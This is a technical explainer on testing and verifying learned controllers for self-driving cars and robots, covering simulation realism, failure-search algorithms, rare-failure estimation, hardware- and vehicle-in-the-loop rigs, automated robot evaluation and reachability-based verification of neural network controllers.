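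Their experiments also show how much can go wrong between the camera and the planner. They trained a network on the box images and then adapted it to realistic ones, keeping the planning part unchanged. With the full adaptation method, the network scored 33.2 out of 100 in a photorealistic simulator. Without the component that pushed the network to represent a real image and its box version in the same way, it scored 18.5. A test of the planning part alone would have missed this difference.

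### Simulators learned from recordings

Artists build the towns in CARLA by hand. A newer approach is to learn the simulator from driving data, which could produce realistic images without the manual work.

Gaussian splatting reconstructs a recorded scene in 3D by representing it as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs and adjusting them until their image from each recorded camera position matches the photograph. A simulator can then draw the scene from positions the camera never visited. HUGSIM, the photorealistic simulator that Rowe and colleagues used, works this way. They found that Gigapixel draws images about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM at 512 × 512 pixels. If Gigapixel's 50,000 steps per second also applied at that size, HUGSIM would produce about 50 images a second, which would be far too slow for millions of runs on a few machines.

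Other simulators generate each frame with a neural network that receives the previous frames and the controller's command. They can show events that nobody recorded. For a robot arm, the network replaces a physics model of whatever the arm is holding. Each frame requires at least one forward pass through a large network, and often several, because many image generators refine a picture in stages. Since each new frame depends on earlier generated ones, the simulator's errors can build up during a run. A distant car might change shape or disappear, and if a crash followed, a tester would have to work out whether the controller or the simulator caused it.

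A simulator needs other road users that behave realistically as well as realistic images. Applied Intuition's SPACeR learns to drive by trial and error among copies of itself, while a second model trained on human driving keeps its behaviour close to that of humans. The company reports a score of 0.74 in a public Waymo challenge that measures how human-like simulated traffic is, compared with about 0.70 for earlier methods of this kind. It also reports fewer collisions and fewer cars leaving the road than with leading models that only imitate recorded driving.

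These checks don't show that a controller would crash as often on the road as it does in the simulator. A good realism score shows that simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic overall, but recorded traffic is mostly uneventful, so a model could score well and still get rare, aggressive lane changes wrong. Cao and colleagues' check of rendered images covered only one planner on one benchmark.

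Rowe and colleagues' results show that the behaviour of other cars can strongly affect a planner's score. They compared two versions of a planner called DrivoR in HUGSIM, one trained on human driving and the other in Gigapixel. The Gigapixel version scored slightly higher overall, at 38.5 against 35.7, but in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, it scored only 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found from the runs that the version trained on human driving tended to go fast and outrun the attacking cars, while the Gigapixel version gave way and got stuck. They have an interest in this explanation because the cautious version is their own, but the collision speeds support it. The faster version's collisions averaged 5.3 m/s, against 2.0 m/s for the cautious one. With less hostile traffic, the two versions might have ranked the other way round in those scenes.

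### Searching for failures with a genetic algorithm

Random tests are wasteful if the controller rarely fails. A common method of search-based testing is a genetic algorithm:

1. Create a small population of random configurations and run each one in the simulator.
2. Give each a fitness score that measures how close it came to a failure, such as the minimum distance between the tested car and any other car.
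3. Select the configurations with the best scores, which here means the smallest distances.
4. Combine the parameters of two selected configurations to make new ones, a step called crossover.
5. Mutate the new configurations by changing some of their values slightly at random.
6. Run the new configurations, let them replace the worst of the old ones, and repeat from step 3 until a failure occurs or the time runs out.

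Suppose another car cuts in ahead of the tested car and is travelling more slowly. A configuration has two parameters, the gap between the cars in metres and the closing speed in metres per second. The controller takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so the minimum distance is:

minimum distance = gap − 0.5 × closing speed − closing speed² / 12

A tester wouldn't know this formula and would need one simulator run for each row of the table.

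| Configuration | Gap | Closing speed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m | 5 m/s | 15.4 m |
| B | 12 m | 3 m/s | 9.8 m |
| C | 25 m | 10 m/s | 11.7 m |
| D | 30 m | 6 m/s | 24.0 m |
| E: gap from B, speed from C | 12 m | 10 m/s | Collision |
| F: gap from C, speed from B | 25 m | 3 m/s | 22.8 m |

The algorithm selects B and C. Neither is close to a crash, but B has a short gap and C a high closing speed, and crossover combines these in E. Mutation then makes small changes to E. If it lengthens the gap from 12 m to 14 m, the cars miss by 0.7 m, so the shortest gap this controller can handle at that speed is between 12 m and 14 m. Some tools look for such pairs deliberately. Ul Haq and colleagues describe one, DeepJanus, which searches for two similar roads where the controller copes with one and fails on the other.

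The search needs a fitness score that improves gradually. Minimum distance works this way, but a rule such as "don't run a red light" gives only a yes or no, so the search can't rank two passing runs by how close they came to breaking the rule. A controller also has to meet several requirements at once, so many-objective search gives each requirement its own fitness score and saves a test for each one the controller violates. MOSA is a well-known many-objective algorithm, and its variant FITEST reduces the population as fewer requirements remain to be violated.

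A genetic algorithm gives up some of the benefit of parallel computers, because each generation has to wait for the previous one. Ul Haq and colleagues gave MOSA and FITEST four hours per session and a population of six. At five minutes a run, one machine completes about 48 runs in that time, or eight generations of six. Neither algorithm did better than random testing. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that the number of possible tests was too large, since a test could consist of up to 2,500 successive changes to the traffic and weather. (Some tools stretch the budget by letting a cheap learned model, called a surrogate, predict the result of most runs.)

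### A trained tester and its replication

To handle these long sequences, Ul Haq and colleagues developed MORLOT, which combines reinforcement learning with many-objective search. MORLOT observes the simulation at each step and chooses one of 17 small actions, whereas a genetic algorithm fixes the whole test in advance. MORLOT can, for example, make the car in front accelerate or steer slightly, turn the pedestrian or thicken the fog. Its reward grows as the tested car gets closer to breaking a requirement.

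MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state encountered. It has a separate table for each of six requirements, such as staying in the lane, avoiding pedestrians and reaching the destination in time. At each step, it usually chooses its action from the table for the requirement that appears closest to being violated, among those not yet violated.

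Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available driving system on CARLA's leaderboard. They ran each testing method for ten four-hour sessions on each of three roads: a straight one, one with a left turn and one with a right turn. On every road, MORLOT made TransFuser violate significantly more of the requirements than random testing, MOSA or FITEST did. The difference was greatest for collisions with other vehicles, which MORLOT caused in 22 of its 30 sessions and the other three methods caused in none of their 90.

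Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison of MORLOT with random testing and found that collisions had not been counted in the same way for the two methods. The program used CARLA's collision sensors for MORLOT. For random testing, its default setting was to calculate the distance between the objects and record a collision only if the distance reached zero. In most collisions the distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the program missed them.

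Giamattei and colleagues ran 20 sessions per road and tried random testing both ways. The table shows the average number of violations per session.

| Road | MORLOT | Random, using sensors | Random, using distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same sensors, random testing and MORLOT did not differ significantly on any road in the share of requirements violated. MORLOT's results matched the original ones, so its apparent advantage came from undercounting the failures that random testing found. Giamattei and colleagues didn't repeat the MOSA and FITEST sessions. Those two algorithms also recorded no vehicle collisions, so the same fault may have affected them, and their poor results against random testing are hard to interpret.

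The replication also explains why MORLOT learned so little. The original paper describes rounding the state, for example by dividing the road into a grid, but in the program that Giamattei and colleagues examined, each state was a string of 19 unrounded values. Two states almost never matched, so MORLOT kept adding new rows to its tables and rarely used what it had learned. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. The reward for getting near them was high, but the car never hit one.

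Giamattei and colleagues then improved the learner by replacing its tables with a neural network, which can treat similar states alike, and giving it one goal, a collision with the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. There it learned to earn a steady reward by bringing the two cars close together without making them collide.

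Reinforcement learning can therefore beat random testing, but the evidence so far covers only one driving system, one type of failure and two roads out of three. The tester also learned less about TransFuser than the number of failures suggests. A developer would probably treat nearly all of these collisions as one fault, because in each the car in front had stopped partly in the lane, often after hitting an obstacle, and TransFuser failed to go around it.

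### Estimating the rate of rare failures

A tester can't convert the failure count from a search into a failure rate in traffic, because nobody knows how likely the search was to produce each configuration. Importance sampling avoids this by choosing the probabilities in advance. The tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

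weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failed runs / total number of runs

Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in 1 of every 1,000 real drives, and the controller crashes in 10% of those drives and never in the others. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A tester who simulates 10,000 drives that match real traffic can expect one crash on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

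Now suppose the tester puts a sharp cut-in into half of the 10,000 drives. About 500 of those 5,000 crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the weights add up to about 1. Dividing by 10,000 drives gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4%. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million drives to be as precise.

The saving depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. The other half of the drives have a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or almost 2. If the controller crashed in one of them, that crash would add about 2 / 10,000 to the estimate and triple it. One unexpected crash in ordinary driving can therefore add more to the estimate than hundreds of expected failures. Situations that the test never includes are a bigger problem, because no weighting can account for them. For example, a simulator without debris will give the same estimate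 however badly the controller handles debris.

The method also needs the true probability of each situation, which must come from a model of real traffic. If sharp cut-ins happen in 3 of every 1,000 drives, each crash should have a weight of 0.006, and the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The tester would still report 1 in 10,000, with the same 4% standard error. More runs would reduce the standard error but would not correct the estimate. The estimate would also be too low if simulated drivers left larger gaps than real ones when they cut in, because the controller would then crash in fewer than 10% of the simulated cut-ins.

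Recorded data limits how accurate the traffic model can be. The 500,000 nine-second training scenarios in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset add up to at most 1,250 hours. An event that happens once in 1,000 hours of driving would appear in them about once, and the 95% confidence interval for the expected count, given one occurrence, runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. A failure rate calculated from that event's estimated frequency would be uncertain by a similar factor, even after a billion simulated runs.

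## Testing with the physical computer and vehicle in the loop

The simulators described so far can pause until the controller responds. If a network takes 150 ms to process an image instead of 15 ms, the simulated car stands still in the meantime, so the extra delay does not affect how well the network drives. A real car keeps moving while the network processes the image. People who would rely most on hardware tests argue that many failures come from the computer as much as from the network, and that these failures appear only when the real computer has to keep up with the plant.

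Delay alone can make a good controller fail. Suppose a controller moves a robot's joint towards its target at a speed proportional to the remaining error, but works from a measurement that is τ seconds old:

rate of change of error at time t = −k × error at time (t − τ)

With k = 10 per second, the joint corrects an error of 1° at 10° per second. The error shrinks smoothly if there is no delay, but with a delay τ the result depends on kτ. Up to about 0.37 (1/e), the error still shrinks without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), the joint overshoots but settles, and above 1.57 each swing is larger than the last. This controller works well with a delay of 15 ms, overshoots before settling with 100 ms, and fails with 200 ms. A simulator that waits for the controller would show no difference between the three delays.

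On a real computer the delay also varies. Perception, planning and other programs share the processor, so a calculation that usually takes 20 ms sometimes has to wait for the processor to be free. A crowded scene can also take longer to process than an empty road. If the delay exceeds the interval between camera images, the next image arrives before the system has responded to the last one.

By default, the simulated cameras in *The CAT Vehicle Testbed* deliver 30 images a second and the laser scanner delivers five scans, so a controller that uses both has to combine data of different ages. The scanner also produces gigabytes of data a minute, which can overload the connection and cause other messages to be lost. Processors and memory also develop faults, and a single flipped bit can change a small steering command into a large one.

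Simulation software can imitate all of these effects by adding delays, deleting images and flipping bits, but only if the tester already knows about them. Testers must measure the delays on the real computer, with everything else running, before they can copy them into a simulator. A delay measured on an empty road could underestimate the delay on a crowded one.

### One cycle on a rig

*ADDT* (2025) presents a simulation platform for finding hidden faults in self-driving systems. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, describe its HIL rig, which consists of a workstation that runs the CARLA simulator and a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. An Ethernet cable connects them. One cycle works as follows:

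1. The workstation renders what the car's cameras would see, as six images of 480 lines or three of 720 lines, and sends them to the Jetson. A new set is due every 100 ms.
2. On the Jetson, a perception network called FastBEV combines the images into an overhead view of the surroundings.
3. A planner uses this view to choose a path.
4. A conventional feedback controller turns the path into driving commands and sends a new one every 10 ms.
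5. The workstation applies each command to the simulated car and moves the car and the traffic forward by the time that has passed.

Ten commands therefore go out for every set of images. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 28 cm between commands and 2.8 m between sets of images.

If the Jetson misses a deadline, the controller would probably also miss it in a car, so the delay is a valid test result. A delay on the workstation is a fault in the test, because the Jetson then receives an image later than a real camera would have delivered it.

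### Why a rig can't run faster

A simulation is real-time if each step takes exactly as long to run as the interval it simulates. The step is typically 1 ms on automotive rigs, according to *Development and Testing of Automotive Ethernet-Networks together in one Tool* (2014). Simulations of some electronic circuits must update hundreds of thousands of times a second.

If a faster workstation simulated two seconds of driving every second, the Jetson's clock would still advance by only one second. A car approaching at 10 m/s would appear to approach at 20 m/s, and a processing delay of 100 ms would take up 200 ms of simulated driving. The controller would face a harder problem than the one it was built for, so a failure would be little evidence of how the real car would perform.

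A simulator that finishes a step early therefore has to wait. In an example from *Virtual Communication Stack* (2020), an event due after 10 ms takes only 3 ms to compute, so a buffer holds it for the remaining 7 ms before passing it to the hardware. A buffer can't fix a late step, so some schedulers, including the one in *Observations on OMNeT++ Real-Time Behaviour* (2017), stop the simulation when one occurs. A good average speed isn't enough. At 1,000 steps a second, a simulator that meets 99.9% of its deadlines still misses one every second on average.

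A simulation without hardware doesn't have to run in real time. *Vessim* (2023), a simulator for the energy use of computing systems, can cover months or years in minutes if every part is simulated, but must run in real time if any part is real. The paper recommends powerful or multiple machines for complex simulations. These help a rig keep up with real time but can't make it run faster than that, so the only way to complete more runs per day with the same hardware in the loop is to build more rigs.

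Researchers have found ways around the constraint, but each makes a HIL test less informative. Processor-in-the-loop testing pauses the simulation while the chip computes, which hides the chip's delay. In *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, Picerno, Koch and colleagues instead emulated an engine's control unit in software and ran the loop 7.5 times faster than real time, but the emulation was simpler than the production unit and did not reproduce the delays and imperfect valve movements of the real parts.

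In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on recordings of physical cars to predict how they move. The network serves as a "digital twin" of a car, and a tester can add more twins to a scene than the laboratory has physical cars. However, a twin may not reproduce behaviour missing from the recordings, and a scene that mixes twins with physical cars still has to run in real time.

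### Dropped frames and flipped bits

Yuan and Kurdahi used the ADDT rig to test how two driving systems cope with faults, the modular system described above and PilotNet, a network that turns images from a front camera directly into steering commands. To imitate a bad camera connection, the rig delays the timestamps on some images. If the delay is too long for the perception network to accept, the image counts as a dropped frame. The table shows the share of runs in which the car completed its task.

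| System and task | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a car | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Modular, sharp curve | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100% | 100% | 94.16% | 90.33% |
| PilotNet, sharp curve | 98.39% | 98.39% | 92.58% | 84.60% |

Overtaking suffered by far the most. Yuan and Kurdahi attribute this to the car needing a steady sequence of images to judge how other vehicles are moving. The decline may be so steep because frames are sometimes lost in quick succession. At 10 frames a second, if each frame has an independent 1% chance of being lost, two in a row are lost about once every 17 minutes. With a 10% chance, two in a row are lost about every 10 seconds, and three in a row about every 100 seconds.

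All twelve figures for the modular system are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each comes from 240 runs. If so, the 54.58% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the decline in overtaking is much too large to be due to chance.

The results also don't show that the Jetson was necessary. A tester could delete 10% of the images in an ordinary simulation, and the paper doesn't report the result of doing so. Tests on a rig could measure how often frames arrive late when the computer is busy, but here the researchers set the loss rate themselves.

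To simulate computing faults, Yuan and Kurdahi used software tools to flip one, three or five bits in the processor and GPU registers used by the perception, planning or control program. Flips in the control program did the most damage and those in perception the least. They explain that control errors directly affect how the vehicle moves. A perception error may disappear when the next image arrives, before it has much effect on the car's path.

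### What a test campaign costs

Each of these tests needs a driving scenario with the right kind of fault, at the right moment and severe enough to matter. Engineers usually write these scenarios by hand. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model, FaultGene, to write them. It takes an ordinary scenario, written as a short program, and a description of the fault, and writes a new program for the rig.

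On 200 combinations of scenario and fault not seen in training, 96% of FaultGene's programs for the modular system compiled, and 93% of those ran to the end. For a language model without the extra training, the figures were 68% and 81%. Overtaking was also the most sensitive task in FaultGene's tests. With 10% of frames dropped, the modular system succeeded in 62.33% of FaultGene's overtaking tests and 54.58% of the hand-made ones. On the other two tasks, it did slightly worse in FaultGene's tests than in the hand-made ones.

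The researchers then estimated how much time FaultGene would save. They assumed that an engineer needs 12 hours to prepare each type of fault and FaultGene needs 10 minutes. Each run takes 12 minutes, of which two are for setting up. For R runs and K fault types:

- hours by hand = 0.2 R + 12 K
- hours with FaultGene = 0.2 R + K / 6

| 1,000 runs, 20 fault types | By hand | With FaultGene |
|---|---|---|
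| Preparation | 240 h | 3.3 h |
| Setting up and running | 200 h | 200 h |
| Total | 440 h | 203.3 h |

FaultGene makes preparation 72 times faster but the whole campaign only 2.16 times faster, because the rig still has to run in real time. The gain is smaller in longer campaigns. With 10,000 runs and the same 20 fault types, the total falls by about 11%, from 2,240 hours to 2,003. A second rig would halve the time for the runs but save little preparation time. In the original example, it would reduce the total to 340 hours with manual preparation or about 103 with FaultGene.

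These figures are the researchers' estimates, not measurements from a real campaign. They leave out the time spent creating FaultGene, which included running generated tests on the rig and comparing them with hand-made versions. Running each of the 600 training examples just once would take 120 hours. The researchers also assumed that every generated test would be usable, but about 11% of FaultGene's programs for the modular system failed to compile or run.

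The rig's hardware is estimated to cost under $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs without a failure, or 25 days on one rig at 12 minutes a run. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take three million such runs, or a year on 69 rigs. The hardware for those rigs would cost less than $345,000, excluding staff, electricity and repairs, which a large company could afford. The runs would need to be varied enough to count as independent. They would also test only a Jetson, so a manufacturer whose cars use a different computer would need many copies of that computer.

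### An engine controller moves to real hardware

Picerno and colleagues found that a learned controller behaved differently on hardware. Their network controlled a diesel engine's exhaust gas recirculation valve, which sends some of the exhaust back into the cylinders. More recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx) but tends to increase soot. Every 0.2 seconds, the network received 13 values, such as engine speed, air pressure and accelerator pedal position, and chose how fast to open or close the valve.

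The network learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined several penalties:

reward = −(a × NOx + b × soot + c × missing air pressure + d × unsafe request + penalty for a failure)

The missing air pressure is the amount by which the pressure falls below the turbocharger's target, and it served as a sign that the engine might lack torque. The weights a to d set how much each goal counts.

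In simulation, the best network produced 7.7% less NOx and 26.5% less soot than the emulated control unit. On the rig, a network transferred unchanged after 150 rounds of training produced 23% less NOx but 30% more soot than the production control unit. Further training on the rig raised the reward slightly but did not improve the balance between NOx and soot.

They concluded that the reward had to change. They continued training the same network on the rig with five weights for NOx, from 0.215 to 0.40, kept the other weights as they were, and chose 0.38. With this reward, they trained four networks that had reached different stages in simulation and a fifth from scratch. The table compares emissions under these networks with those under the production control unit.

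| Training rounds in simulation | Hours on the rig to the best reward | NOx | Soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | −1.2% | −0.1% |
| 25 | 205 | −2.2% | −1.5% |
| 120 | 156 | −2.5% | −5.9% |
| 150 | 32 | −0.1% | −5.8% |
| 180 | 134 | −1.0% | −9.0% |

All five beat the production unit on both pollutants, though by much less than the best network had beaten the emulated unit in simulation. Picerno and colleagues highlight the network with 150 rounds of earlier training, which needed 5.9 times fewer hours on the rig than the one trained from scratch. Including 40 hours in simulation, its training took 72 hours, 2.6 times faster than the 189 hours needed from scratch.

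Even the 32-hour figure may be optimistic. The network with 180 rounds of earlier training needed 134 hours on the rig, and the one with 25 rounds took longer than the network trained from scratch. The paper gives only one rig run for each starting point, so luck could explain much of the 32-hour result. The search for the new reward weight also took rig time, which the comparison doesn't seem to include.

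The rig was slow for reasons besides the real-time limit. Each training round used 9,200 steps of 0.2 seconds, or 31 minutes of driving. A round averaged about 67 minutes on the rig and 16 minutes in simulation, so more than half of the rig's time must have gone to other work, including validation drives and data transfer.

Much of the engine was still simulated, including its combustion and emissions. The network ran on the rig's simulation computer and sent its requests to the production control unit. The experiment therefore shows that real valves and production software can disrupt a policy learned in simulation, but not how much soot a real engine would produce or whether the production unit has enough computing power to run the network.

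### Real vehicles in simulated streets

HIL still relies on a model of how the vehicle moves, and the detail of that model can affect the result. *Hardware-In-the-Loop for Connected Automated Vehicles Testing in Real Traffic* (Kim, Tay and colleagues, 2019) tested a conventional cruise controller that predicts the car's motion and is designed to slow the car by coasting instead of braking. With a detailed vehicle model, the car braked slightly as it caught up with a slower one. The researchers attribute this to differences between the detailed model and the simpler one inside the controller. In a second test, on a simulated city street, the simulation and the controller used the same model of forward motion, and the car slowed without braking. The traffic also differed, so the two tests are only loosely comparable.

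Kim and colleagues designed their rig so that a real car could replace the vehicle model. The controller runs on two computers of the kind the car would carry. They exchange messages with the vehicle model over a CAN bus, the standard network connecting a car's electronic parts. A real car on a dynamometer uses the same messages, so the controller needs no changes.

A full-size ViL test without a dynamometer needs open ground and a way to stop the car. The vehicle in *The CAT Vehicle Testbed* is a Ford Escape hybrid that a computer can steer, accelerate and brake. It can drive on data from simulated sensors, and its operators carry a wireless emergency stop. In a competition, student teams developed their software in simulation, then reproduced their results on the real car with less than two days of access.

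Zhang and colleagues saved space by using cars at one-tenth scale in a room measuring 7 m by 3 m. Each position in the room corresponds to one in a simulated neighbourhood of 70 m by 30 m, with five pedestrian crossings and two T-junctions. The loop works as follows:

1. The host computer calculates what each car's sensors would detect in the neighbourhood and sends the data over a network.
2. A controller on the car's own computer chooses a steering angle and a speed.
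3. The car drives across the floor, onto which a projector shows the streets from above.
4. Motion-capture cameras measure its position and speed.
5. The host computer moves the virtual car to the matching place and updates what its sensors detect.

Lambertenghi and colleagues' rig, described earlier, also used a model car and motion capture, but its controller ran on a workstation. Running the controller on the car tests it under the limits of a small computer. Zhang and colleagues' rig comes with conventional controllers for path following and cruise control, which users can replace with their own.

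The rig is a limited test of timing and vehicle motion. Its messages travel through ROS, a widely used set of robot software that doesn't guarantee when a message will arrive. Zhang and colleagues had difficulty determining the interval between messages, which made it hard to model the cars accurately.

A small car also doesn't reproduce the grip of a large one. If the rig runs in real time, a virtual car braking at 8 m/s² corresponds to a model car braking at 0.8 m/s². The model's tyres are then far from sliding, while a full-size car's tyres would be close to their limit even on dry asphalt. A controller could therefore stop the model car without skidding in the laboratory but make a full-size car skid on a real road.

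### Repeated trials on physical robots

Robot arms are easier to test physically than cars because they stay in one place and a failed attempt rarely does much damage. The tests mainly take up people's time, because after each trial someone has to decide whether the robot succeeded, put the objects back and start again. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that evaluating OpenVLA, a network that controls robot arms from images and written instructions, took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human work.

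They built stations that do most of this work automatically. Each has an arm that costs less than $3,500, a webcam and a simple task, such as opening a drawer, moving a plastic aubergine or folding a cloth. After the network under test finishes its attempt, a classifier decides from the camera image whether it succeeded. They made the classifier by training an existing vision-language model on about 1,000 example images. A second network, trained on about 100 demonstrations, then resets the scene, for example by closing the drawer. If the reset keeps failing or a motor won't restart, the system sends a message to a person on call.

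Over 24 hours, the drawer station completed about 850 episodes and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues also give a more cautious figure of 500 episodes a day. A person would have worked slightly faster but spent about 16 hours on the same trials. The researchers estimate the human time with AutoEval at three minutes, not counting the one to three hours needed to set up a new task. The arm also stands idle until help arrives, which could take hours at night.

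The hardware also changes during a long test. In a series of 450 trials of one network over about 11 hours, the success rate stayed within the usual variation for the first 350 trials and then fell. Zhou and colleagues blame overheated motors, and they now pause the arm for 20 minutes every six hours. A developer who tested one network in the morning and another in the evening could have mistaken this decline for a difference between the networks. Alternating between the networks during the day would reduce this risk.

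AutoEval repeats any trial in which a motor fails and leaves the failed attempt out of the success rate. This is reasonable if the arm is at fault, but many of these failures happened because the arm hit something hard while the network under test was controlling it. Leaving them out could make a rough controller look better than it is, although the final report does list how often the motors had to restart.

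The automatic results are good enough for comparing networks. Their average correlation with results from human-run trials was 0.94 across six networks and five tasks. They are much less suited to proving that failures are rare. At 850 episodes a day, a station could complete 3,000 runs in three and a half days, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if the oracle were perfect. But when the researchers checked 50 trials of the aubergine task, they found three in which the reset had failed and the classifier had wrongly recorded a success. An error rate of around 6% would hide far more failures than a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows.

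A physical trial can also leave out the timing effects that HIL tests are meant to reveal. On the two stations that Zhou and colleagues opened to other researchers, users run their networks on their own servers and send commands over the internet. The arm completes each movement before it takes the next command, so a slow network makes the trial longer but doesn't cause the arm to act on an old image.

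## Proving the closed loop safe instead of sampling it

Test runs without failures can put a statistical limit on the failure rate, but they can't rule out failure from an untested starting state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a controller in a safety-critical system therefore needs guarantees that testing alone can't provide.

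The state of a two-link pendulum consists of four numbers, an angle and a speed for each link. Suppose its controller fails only when all four start in the top 5% of their ranges. Only 1 in 160,000 random starting states meets this condition, so 3,000 random runs have a 98% chance of missing the failure. The tester could then correctly claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but not that the controller is safe from every state in those ranges.

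A proof covers every starting state in a chosen set at once. It also needs a mathematical model of the plant and a property to prove. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses two kinds of property. An "avoid" property holds if the plant never enters an unsafe state, and a "reach" property holds if it gets to a goal within a time limit.

### Reachability analysis step by step

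The usual method for proving an avoid property over a fixed period is reachability analysis:

1. Start from a set of states, usually a range for each variable.
2. Calculate bounds on every command the network could give for a state in the set.
3. Use these bounds and the plant model to calculate bounds on every possible next state.
4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the end of the period.

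The calculated set must include every state the plant can reach, and it may include some the plant cannot. If the set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe for the whole period. If it contains one, the result is "unknown", because either the controller fails or the bounds are too loose.

Bounds can be loose even for a simple loop. Let x be a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and u the distance it moves in one step. The plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the controller is u = −0.5x, and x starts in [0.8, 1.0]. The robot halves its distance from the wall at every step.

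A tool that bounds the network and the plant separately first finds that u lies in [−0.5, −0.4]. It then adds the lowest x to the lowest u and the highest x to the highest u, which gives [0.3, 0.6] as the bounds on the next x. For the second step, u lies in [−0.3, −0.15], and the same calculation gives [0.0, 0.45].

| Step | True set | Bounds if x and u are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1.0] | [0.8, 1.0] |
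| 1 | [0.4, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.6] |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.25] | [0.0, 0.45] |

From every starting state, the robot would meet a requirement to stay at least 0.1 m from the wall during these two steps, but the tool can't prove it.

The lower bound of 0.3 combines x = 0.8 with u = −0.5, which the controller commands only when x = 1.0. In the real loop, a robot that starts further away moves further, so the range narrows. The independent calculation ignores this relationship and adds the widths of x and u. The bounds therefore become 1.5 times as wide at each step, while the true set halves in width. After ten steps, the bounds are 11.5 m wide and the true set is 0.2 mm wide.

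A better tool keeps u as a formula in x. Substituting −0.5x for u gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), and the bounds match the true sets exactly. A neural network's output rarely follows a single straight line, so tools enclose it between two lines. If a tool can show only that u is within 0.02 of −0.5x, the next state is within 0.02 of 0.5x. The bounds are then [0.38, 0.52] after one step and [0.17, 0.28] after two. They are slightly too wide but still prove that the robot stays at least 0.1 m from the wall.

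According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools that passed a network's bounds to a separate plant analysis often had large errors of this kind. A tool that reduces the set to a separate range for each variable after every step can also lose the relationships between variables, such as position and speed. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, carries the formulas from one time step to the next to avoid this.

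Splitting the starting set also tightens the bounds. If the tool analyses [0.8, 0.9] and [0.9, 1.0] separately, the independent calculation gives [0.1, 0.35] after two steps instead of [0.0, 0.45]. But each piece still grows by half at every step. The tool would need 58 pieces to keep each one no wider than the original set after ten steps. If four variables behaved this way, it would need more than 11 million. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to limit this growth by combining the forward calculation with one that works backwards in time.

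### Why proofs get harder as networks grow

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input is positive for every state in the set, or negative for every state, the unit acts as a linear function. If the sign is undecided, the proof must cover two linear cases. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 10 such units can produce 1,024 cases and 20 can produce more than a million.

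The number of inputs to the network limits how many combinations of signs can occur. With two inputs, 20 units in one layer produce at most 211 linear cases. With four inputs the limit is 6,196, and with 20 inputs all of the roughly one million combinations can occur. Depth adds computation because each layer can divide the cases from the one before. The bounds also tend to loosen from layer to layer, which leaves more signs undecided.

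A longer period increases the computation in a similar way, because the loop runs the network again at every step. A controller with two hidden layers of 64 units that issues 30 commands adds 3,840 units to the calculation.

Verifiers avoid listing all the cases by bounding each undecided unit's output between straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, a ReLU's output is at least 0 and at most 0.5z + 0.5. If the resulting bounds prove the property, the verifier can stop. Otherwise it picks a unit, analyses the positive and negative cases separately, and discards each case as soon as it proves the property there. This method, called branch and bound, suits GPUs well. Li and colleagues say that alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier, can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. Every known method still takes exponential time in the worst case.

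Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for the effect of network width using three pairs of image classifiers, each a normal and a wider version. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image, for 10,000 images per network, to determine whether a small change to the pixels could alter the classification.

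| Images and largest pixel change | Timeouts, normal network | Timeouts, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

In the first pair, the wide network classified 85.4% of the original images correctly, and the normal network 83.5%. But the verifier could prove the wide network's answers correct and stable for only 60.3% of the images, against 66.0% for the normal network. A developer who wants a proof may therefore prefer a less accurate network. The middle row shows that extra width doesn't always matter.

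### Proofs about a single network's output

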